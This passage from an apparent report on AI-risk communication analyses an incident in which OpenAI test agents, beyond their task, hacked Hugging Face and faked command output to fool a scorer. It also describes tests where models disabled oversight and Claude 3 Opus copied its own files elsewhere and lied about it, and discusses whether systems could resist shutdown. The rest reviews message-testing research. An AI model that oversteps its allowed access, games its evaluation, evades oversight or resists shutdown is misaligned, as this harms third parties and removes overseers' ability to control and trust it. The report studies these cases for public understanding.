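The difficulty of the tasks seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

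The text that the agents produced as they worked doesn't read like a plan for revenge. One agent described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, then continued after a fellow agent posted "GO". Several refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud service only as a simulation. The agents still obtained some private data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild computers and replace passwords and keys.

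On 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. It also said its monitoring software, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In later trials, giving a model the public ChatGPT's instructions and software setup could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. These are OpenAI's own findings, made with hindsight. METR and Redwood agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, so they did not check whether the safeguards would have worked.

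### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Several experts think the incident was less novel than it sounds. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that getting past restrictions and hacking into servers are what such systems do in this kind of test, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, similarly argued to Live Science that people had relaxed the controls on a test that rewarded reaching an objective, then underestimated how well the model would find an unexpected route to it. A researcher told Scientific American that the test appeared neither well isolated nor well monitored.

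OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this criticism. Staff had warning signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and each time testing either continued or resumed after a pause. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face.

The attacker, however, was unusual. In most break-ins, a person chooses the target. Here the tasks told agents to attack the software in the test, and some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the test. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers considered the attack noisy, preventable and based on old techniques, although OpenAI says the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. Weak security let the agents get out, and their training helps explain why they kept trying. If OpenAI fixed only the security, its next model might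 have the same tendency.

Others suspect that OpenAI's announcement was meant as publicity. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that it was a PR exercise first and an admission of fault second. A company does benefit when people think its models are powerful. But the basic facts don't depend on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation.

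The incident is good evidence that AI agents can do serious, unintended things over several days without their developer noticing. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out an attack like this.

The incident is much weaker evidence about public products because the usual guardrails were off. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus treats the result as something like an upper limit on what the models might do. He goes too far in calling it a training exercise and not a real-life incident, because the agents broke into a real company. AI companies also need to test models without all their safeguards, so a danger that exists only during testing still matters.

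The incident also does not show that AI systems have secret plans of their own. In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the models had followed the goal they were given and had shown no sign of scheming or trying to mislead their users. Investigators later found that agents had faked command output in more than 7% of the records examined. The fakes were easy to spot, and the agents seemed mostly to be trying to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "no sign" now looks slightly too strong, but there is still no evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

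Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not correct its agents until it knew what they were doing, but it began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. The incident therefore does not meet the strict definition used by Bengio and colleagues, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

### Three headlines

Most people saw only a headline about the break-in. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the phrase "went rogue" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's statement did not use it. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a blog post by ndurner, is at the other extreme. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* is more accurate than either.

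| Headline | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|
| "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" (Fatimah) | The AI turned against its makers and chose a goal of its own |
| "The OpenAI 'rogue AI' that wasn't" (ndurner) | Nothing important happened |
| "OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models" (Axios) | An OpenAI model was responsible for a real break-in |

The blogger is right that no machine rebelled, but a reader could take the headline to mean that the whole story was false. The Axios headline also leaves out that two models were involved, and someone might assume that a criminal had used one of them. A fuller version would be "OpenAI models broke into another company during a test, and nobody had told them to." It is longer, but it rules out both a human attacker and a machine rebellion.

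### "Wanted" and "cheated"

Critics often warn that human-like language about AI misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such language changes people's opinions. The study analysed 815 responses from Americans without a background in computer science, recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026.

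Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four of the five reading packets were neutral. Two covered large language models and two covered recommendation systems, such as software that suggests films. For each subject, one version described the AI in human-like terms and the other did not. For example, one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, which 97 people read, warned of severe dangers from AI.

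When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including beliefs about losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive.

The warning had a larger effect. On five-point scales, readers rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower after reading it, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The change in their beliefs about loss of control was inconclusive, partly because the questions asked afterwards were more extreme, including one about whether people might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points among readers of the neutral packets but by only 0.14 among readers of the warning. The warning may therefore have kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been, although the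 researchers did not test that comparison.

One reading session can't show how years of human-like language affect public opinion, and people on Prolific are not typical of the public. The study also measured readers' opinions but not whether they understood why an AI system behaves as it does. A reader who wrongly believes that AI resents people could give the same answer about loss of control as one who understands the system's behavior.

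Communicators can therefore use some human-like words, but they should choose accurate ones. "Cheated" is fair if the next sentence explains what happened, because anyone can check the conduct against the rules of the test. "Wanted" is riskier because it suggests a feeling. "Its training had rewarded high scores" is longer but gives the cause. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) described the attack as "a multistep plot of its own creation", and the word "plot" makes the agents sound like conspirators.

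Removing all human-like language can also mislead. Hou and colleagues often removed it by describing AI as a tool that people use. A writer who did the same for the July incident might write "OpenAI used its models to hack Hugging Face", which is false.

### Science-fiction comparisons

People think of films whether or not the communicator mentions them. One reader commenting under Hugging Face's announcement called the attack "Literally the plot of terminator 2", and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. The software developer Simon Willison described the incident as science fiction that had happened.

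Such comparisons can help by giving listeners a familiar example of a machine doing something nobody ordered, and by making a story about servers and test scores easier to remember. They also let the speaker acknowledge what many people are already thinking.

Mentioning *The Terminator* can mislead listeners, because in the film a computer system becomes self-aware and decides to destroy humanity. They may conclude that loss of control requires a conscious machine that hates people, and then dismiss the danger because ChatGPT is plainly nothing like that.

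A better comparison is the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps fetching water until the room floods. The broom has no grudge against the apprentice, who doesn't know how to stop it. The comparison is imperfect because the broom does exactly what it was told, while the July agents went well beyond their task. If someone in the audience brings up *The Terminator* first, a speaker could reply, "As in the film, nobody ordered the attack. But these agents were trying to pass a test and had no interest in hurting anyone."

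### "Why not just switch it off?"

If someone asks "Why not just switch it off?", a short answer might be, "People usually can. OpenAI stopped its agents in July once it realised what they were doing, but they had broken into another company a week earlier. To switch a system off, someone has to notice the problem, decide to act and be able to reach every copy."

The main difficulty in July was noticing the problem, but deciding what to do about it was also hard. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. An alert can be a false alarm, and stopping a test causes delays and costs money. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff must pause a test. Similar decisions would be harder if hospitals or banks depended on the system.

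OpenAI could reach every copy in July because the models ran on its own computers. The company deactivated the research model, encrypted its files and restricted access to them. Nolan notes that if a model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, people might have been unable to find it or shut it down. The same is true of downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

It is less certain whether a stronger system would resist being switched off. It could do so without fearing death, because a system that is off can't finish its task, and training that rewards finished tasks might also reward avoiding shutdown. Some tests point in this direction. Nolan describes experiments by the research group Apollo Research in which several older models tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers. One, Claude 3 Opus, copied what appeared to be its own files to another server and then lied about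 it. The researchers had strongly instructed the models to pursue a goal, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but don't establish that it is common.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two US lawmakers, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the break-in. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. That would help with a model on a company's own computers, but somebody would still have to notice the problem in time.

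## Choosing which harms to lead with

Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with familiar harms such as job losses, with human extinction, or with a recent incident. Some evidence supports each approach, but the researchers measured different things.

### Three strategies

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise, chiefly those to jobs and children. It argues that three years of prominent extinction warnings failed to produce a mass movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers with no link to their own lives. Concern about jobs and children could instead build pressure for general rules, such as safety tests before release, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. The paper accepts that lawmakers might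 just set an age limit for chatbots and stop there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer to state the extinction danger plainly. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence created by any company with methods like today's will kill everyone, so governments should agree to prevent its creation. A campaign about jobs could hardly justify such a drastic measure. Soares has also urged people who share his fears to voice them openly, because he finds that listeners take a warning more seriously when the speaker doesn't seem embarrassed by it.

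A third approach begins with present harms and works towards future ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers open with concerns such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. They would then describe the Hugging Face break-in, discuss catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and finish with what governments could do.

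### What people say would move them to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their approach on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents came from five online panel providers rather than a probability sample. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

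The survey tested 18 messages to find out which would prompt people to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or write to their representative. It used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), in which each question shows four messages chosen at random and people pick the most and least compelling. Making people choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people rate everything highly. The 1,063 respondents each answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,540 times.

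A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people chose it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. In a made-up example, a message that appeared 3,540 times, with 1,200 choices as most compelling and 600 as least compelling, would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +17%. A message that people chose equally often as most and least compelling would score zero.

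Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children did well more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. The messages also varied in style, for example by telling a story or appealing to consensus, but theme mattered more than style.

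Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, despite the study summary's description of it as the lowest "across all demographics". Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Weapons is the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, so misuse may be an easier way to introduce catastrophic risk than extinction. This would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear humans using AI to do harm than fear AI agents acting on their own.

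### What last place means

A MaxDiff test ranks messages against one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero, and some messages must fall below zero even if all 18 would motivate people to call. The extinction messages' last-place ranking therefore doesn't show that they put people off or that people didn't believe them. Nobody measured respondents' beliefs before and after they read the messages.

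Each message was shown thousands of times, so its own score is fairly precise, but three messages can't represent every possible warning about extinction. The mental health theme shows how much one message can affect a theme's average. A message in which someone said an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real scored so badly that it pulled the average down from about zero.

Short messages also favour familiar harms. Most people know what it means to lose a job, but a reader who has never heard how people might lose control of AI can't learn it from one sentence. A low score for a short message about extinction is therefore weak evidence about how well a good ten-minute explanation would work.

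People may also be wrong about what would motivate them to act. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be a less useful theme for campaigners than its winning test score suggests.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology founder, describes a British trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the scores are relative to it, so extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people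 would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last in both countries, which makes that finding more credible. But in Britain, jobs did much worse than environmental harms. Rankings cover only the themes tested, and the American test left out environmental harms, so we don't know how they would have ranked there.

People may not act on the harm that worries them most. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a Social Change Lab trial found that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, but that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People fighting a planned data centre next door can be angry with an identifiable owner, appeal to a council that can refuse permission, and see whether they have won.

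The blog post also compares real campaigns. About 300 people attended a February 2026 march in London organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not quite fair, because joining a march takes much more effort than signing a petition.

### How far a plain warning can change minds

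The Harvard event on 11 March 2026 devoted about an hour to the extinction argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

The 20-point rise in the median estimate makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same range.

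*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks down the changes by how much people said they already knew about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
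| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% in the top row is only nine of 15 people. The fall among experts is even less certain because it comes from two people. Most experts had probably heard the arguments before, so they had little reason to change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests another explanation, that experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments. One was that models trained on human writing might be easier to keep in line with human values.

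The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93% already agreed before the talk that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so the speaker was helping to assess his own talk. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results would overstate its effect.

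A much shorter explanation may also change minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

These results are compatible with the message test. An argument can raise people's estimates of a risk even if a one-line version would rank last in a test of what would make them act. The Harvard survey had no question about whether people planned to act.

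### Using a real incident

Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In its dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they heard a script.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script's writers cited warnings from company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence that catastrophic risks were credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the writers replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect, and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

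The likely reason is that a chief executive's warning is a prediction, and accepting it means trusting both his judgment and his motives for warning people about his own product. Conservatives who doubted either had no other reason to believe the warning. The break-in had already happened, at another company, so people could take the danger seriously without trusting Altman.

However, the new script also openly acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them. The incident or either of these other changes could have helped. Engagious doesn't report testing the break-in without the present harms first, so we can't tell whether the opening about jobs and children is necessary. It also doesn't give the number of participants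 or say who paid for the research.

In the first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" as an idea but more open to specific measures. A campaigner who only wants support for an incident-reporting law may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

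### Does talk of death make people turn away?

Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on terror management theory, which holds that people defend their existing beliefs more strongly when reminded of death. On this account, "everyone dies" catches people's attention, but they then dismiss the warning to protect themselves from it. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that this happens with messages about AI. The theory is also less secure than it once seemed. In Many Labs 4, a large replication project, 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death and did not find the predicted effect.

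Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, is more directly relevant. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same frightening message can lead some people to act but not others. In this model, people first judge the threat, and ignore it if it seems minor or unlikely to affect them. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

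The model comes down to four questions. A warning about smoking answers them more easily than a warning about AI:

| The listener's question | Smoking | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Cancer or heart disease | Possibly human extinction |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, if I smoke | Yes, but experts disagree about how likely it is |
| Would the proposed action work? | Quitting lowers the risk | A law or treaty might, if companies and countries obeyed it |
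| Can I do it? | It is hard, but many people manage | I can contact a representative, but I can't pass a law |

In 2015, the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined earlier studies of fear appeals, covering 248 groups and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals had a small but useful effect, changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

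Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they described a severe threat that could affect the listener, when they told people what they could do, and when the action was needed only once. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that frightening messages make people turn away, and with the strictest reading of Witte's model, which would predict some backfiring when a message offers no remedy.

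But much of this research concerned health, where people can often protect themselves by changing their own behaviour. No one can protect themselves from a loss of control of AI that way. Effective action depends on governments and companies, and a listener may reasonably doubt that one voter makes much difference. So although the meta-analysis shows that fear can persuade people, it can't show that fear of extinction will persuade them to act on AI.

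Extinction may have come last in the message tests because people saw no personal connection to it and no obvious remedy, and a communicator can do something about both. These explanations are at least as plausible as people's reluctance to think about death, which is probably not the main reason.

### Fatalism

Fatalism is a different problem from fear, because a fatalist sees no point in acting, while a frightened person may still want to. Fatalism could help explain why most of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely didn't rank AI as a top issue, although they weren't asked why.

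Some participants in the dial tests also doubted that anything would work. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men thought American rules would not restrain China at all, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. A message that described only the danger would have left all these doubts in place.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to connect real-life examples to policy changes. The report deals mainly with bias and harm to marginalised communities, but the advice also applies to larger dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* similarly recommends keeping the conversation constructive.

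Yudkowsky and Soares's title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less fatalistic than it sounds, because it implies that people can avoid the outcome by not building the AI. Readers can't stop the companies themselves, so a speaker who uses the line should explain who could and what listeners could ask them to do.

Telling people that "AI companies are racing towards something that will kill us all" gives them no reason to do anything. A better version would be "AI companies are trying to build systems that they might be unable to control. Two members of Congress have proposed a law that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. You can ask your representative whether they support it." The law wouldn't prevent every loss of control, and the speaker shouldn't suggest that it would. Exaggerating what the law would do may persuade a few more people to act, but those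 who discover the exaggeration have a new reason to think that nothing works.

### Present harms and the distraction objection

Critics object that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this view, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords considered fears of human extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as disinformation.

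*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain recruited through Prolific. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

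The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms.

The only hint that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms came in the second experiment, where readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing, and it did not appear in the third experiment.

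Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people worry more about present harms than about existential ones. Their participants thought present harms were more likely and AI more capable of causing them, but expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened. Many people may therefore doubt that a catastrophe will happen but still think it would matter if it did.

The experiments are good evidence that worry about one danger doesn't push out worry about another, at least immediately after people read a few headlines. They don't show whether catastrophic risk takes up time and money that would otherwise go to other problems. That could happen even if people worry about both, because parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings and foundations have limited grant money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding and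 regulatory attention remain an open question. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

The opposite distraction, where present harms draw attention away from loss of control, matters more for Trippenbach's strategy. People who join a campaign about jobs may never become interested in loss of control, and might be satisfied with a retraining programme. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion is about whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, so it provides little evidence about the reverse.

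Present harms can also bring in people who reject the extinction argument. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* called extinction risk "massively overblown" and would not join a movement devoted only to it, partly because it might feed the companies' marketing hype. They would join one about harms that are already visible. We can't tell from one comment how common this view is, but a campaign that opens with extinction will probably lose such people at once.

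### Do the 2025 rankings still hold?

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when they could fairly describe an AI takeover as unprecedented. There has still been no takeover, but there is now a well-documented case of AI agents attacking a company without being instructed to.

Their own theory implies that such a case should help, because they cite the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot. Extinction warnings had produced no comparable rise. The break-in gave people a vivid example, and the response in the second round of dial tests fits the explanation that the subject had lacked one.

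The break-in is a useful example only for people who know about it, and most participants in the August groups hadn't heard of it weeks after it became public. Quinnipiac found about as much pessimism in September as in March, so national opinion also seems to have changed little despite the news.

Even the trend before the summer is uncertain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation as finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works for Seismic, and colleagues say it was steady at around 60%. The two accounts may rely on different questions, so neither is a firm baseline for measuring change.

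The themes in the October test are probably more out of date than their ranking. The test had no message about data centres, but by mid-2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. A new test should include that theme, along with a message about loss of control that describes a real incident. Until then, it is reasonable to expect that messages about jobs and children would still beat an abstract warning about extinction, but how they would compare with the story of the break-in is unknown.

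### Matching the lead to the aim

No opening is best for everything, because a message that gets signatures may explain very little. These are the choices that the evidence best supports for each aim:

| Aim | Opening | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people understand loss of control | A real incident | It shows how a system can do harm that nobody ordered |
| Make people take extinction more seriously | A plain statement, with time for the argument and objections | Estimates rose at Harvard, mostly among newcomers |
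| Win support for a safety rule | A present harm, then the specific rule | People in the dial tests supported such rules even if catastrophe didn't worry them |
| Get people to act | A present harm that makes them angry and that they can do something about | Environmental harms led the British trial, and anger predicted action |

The evidence in the third row comes from a few focus groups, and the fourth row relies on a second-hand account of the British trial. Anger may also lead a campaign to choose a target that has little to do with the danger. For example, stopping a data centre might save a town's water supply without making any AI model safer.

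A real incident is usually the best opening for the informed audience. These people have heard of OpenAI and probably know that AI may affect jobs, so they don't need a long introduction to either. The break-in gives them something new and leads directly to what a more capable system might do. A speaker who wants to explain misuse can begin with a recent cyberattack for the same reason.

A speaker who starts with harms to jobs or children and intends to move on to extinction should explain how they are connected. One honest link is that companies are releasing systems they don't fully understand. This can expose a child to a harmful chatbot now and could make a stronger system hard to control later. Without such a link, people who came to hear about their children's safety may feel that the speaker used the topic to get them to attend.

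## Choosing who speaks and how sure to sound

Leaders of AI companies have given some of the best-known warnings about AI, but most Americans have little or no trust in them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of adults had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% had "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. Listeners may therefore dismiss a sound warning because of who gives it. They may also dismiss a speaker who sounds too certain, especially one who predicts an event by a date that passes without it.

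### Trust in AI companies

Anthropic (2026) published a similar finding about its own industry. The company had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and asked which institutions they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
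| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The large sample gives a margin of error of only 0.6 points, although it came from YouGov's opt-in panel. Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that people trusted AI companies least, so its sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the result. People who used AI every day both at work and at home, about 6% of Americans, trusted every institution more than the public did, but supported government involvement in AI about as strongly as the public.

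The two polls covered different kinds of trust, and neither measured whether people believe a company that calls its own product dangerous. Someone might oppose letting a tobacco company write health rules but still believe it when it admits that smoking causes cancer.

Trust also differs between companies and between parties. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap for Anthropic in 2026 was 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Democrats may therefore be more suspicious than Republicans of a warning from OpenAI, while a warning from Anthropic probably has no such disadvantage with either party.

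A company's good reputation doesn't necessarily extend to its chief executive. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab poll that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. In the poll, 69% said they didn't trust Sam Altman, and only 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the best-rated of the nine executives. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four didn't trust Dario Amodei, although he has warned about AI more openly than most of his rivals.

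Some of these young adults probably distrusted Amodei because they had never heard of him, but his warnings still don't seem to have earned him much trust in this age group. Amodei has called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of scepticism about big institutions. If he is right, replacing one chief executive with another as its speaker would not help a campaign much.

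### Possible speakers

Each kind of speaker knows something the others don't, and gives listeners a different reason for doubt:

| Speaker | Can speak from experience about | Why a listener may doubt them |
|---|---|---|
| Company head | What the company's models can do and what its staff fear | Gains from attention and investment |
| Independent scientist | How the systems work and how strong the evidence is | Often can't examine unreleased models |
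| Former employee | How a company makes decisions | May hold a grudge or still own shares |
| Government official | Attacks that victims haven't made public | Serves a government the listener may oppose |
| Local figure, such as a hospital manager | What an attack did to a place the audience knows | Has no special knowledge of future AI |

Independent scientists are the safest general choice because people trust them most, though the figure is only 43%. A scientist described as independent who has taken money from an AI company or a campaign group should say so at the start, because listeners who find out later may feel deceived.

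Former employees can attract a lot of attention. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that one post in his thread drew 24 million views and that staff at several AI companies then spoke out too. The view count doesn't measure how many people believed him. Coxon was well placed to say what his colleagues feared, but working at an AI company doesn't by itself make someone good at predicting human extinction.

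The low figures for government are a reason not to rely on American officials alone. They are less relevant to a specialist agency such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which can describe attacks it has seen. The 19% for state and local government is also weak evidence about local speakers, since people may distrust their state government and still believe the manager of their own hospital.

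A campaign can use more than one speaker, so that nobody has to claim expertise they lack. A hospital manager could describe a week without computers, and a scientist could then explain how AI helped the attackers.

### Are company warnings marketing?

Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to advertise their products. A company that says its model could threaten humanity is also saying that the model is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Frightening lawmakers might also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

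The usual reply is that such warnings are admissions against interest. Courts in many countries give some weight to statements that harm the speaker, because people seldom invent damaging claims about themselves. Few other businesses tell customers that their product might kill everyone. Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", which would mean the public hears a milder version than their colleagues do.

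Neither argument works for every warning. A company risks little by predicting that future AI may be dangerous, and the prediction may impress investors. It risks more by admitting that it did something wrong. When OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and had let testing continue, it gave its critics evidence of carelessness and got no obvious advertising benefit.

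Communicators who quote the warning in Anthropic's prospectus should explain that it is a legal disclosure, not an advertisement or a confession. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors may sue over a danger that a company left out, so lawyers have a reason to include even unlikely disasters.

A warning can also be both sincere and useful to the company. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have put p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, at about 10–25% while their companies continue building. Critics may conclude that the three men don't believe their own estimates, but each may think a rival would build the technology anyway and do it less safely. Outsiders can't know what they privately believe.

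If company heads' warnings are advertising, they may not be working on the public, since Axios reports that executives' predictions about jobs are adding to Americans' unease. Communicators can usually avoid arguing about company heads' motives by choosing evidence that doesn't depend on those motives, such as the Hugging Face break-in. That story worked better than company heads' warnings in the Engagious dial tests.

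### Scientist or journalist

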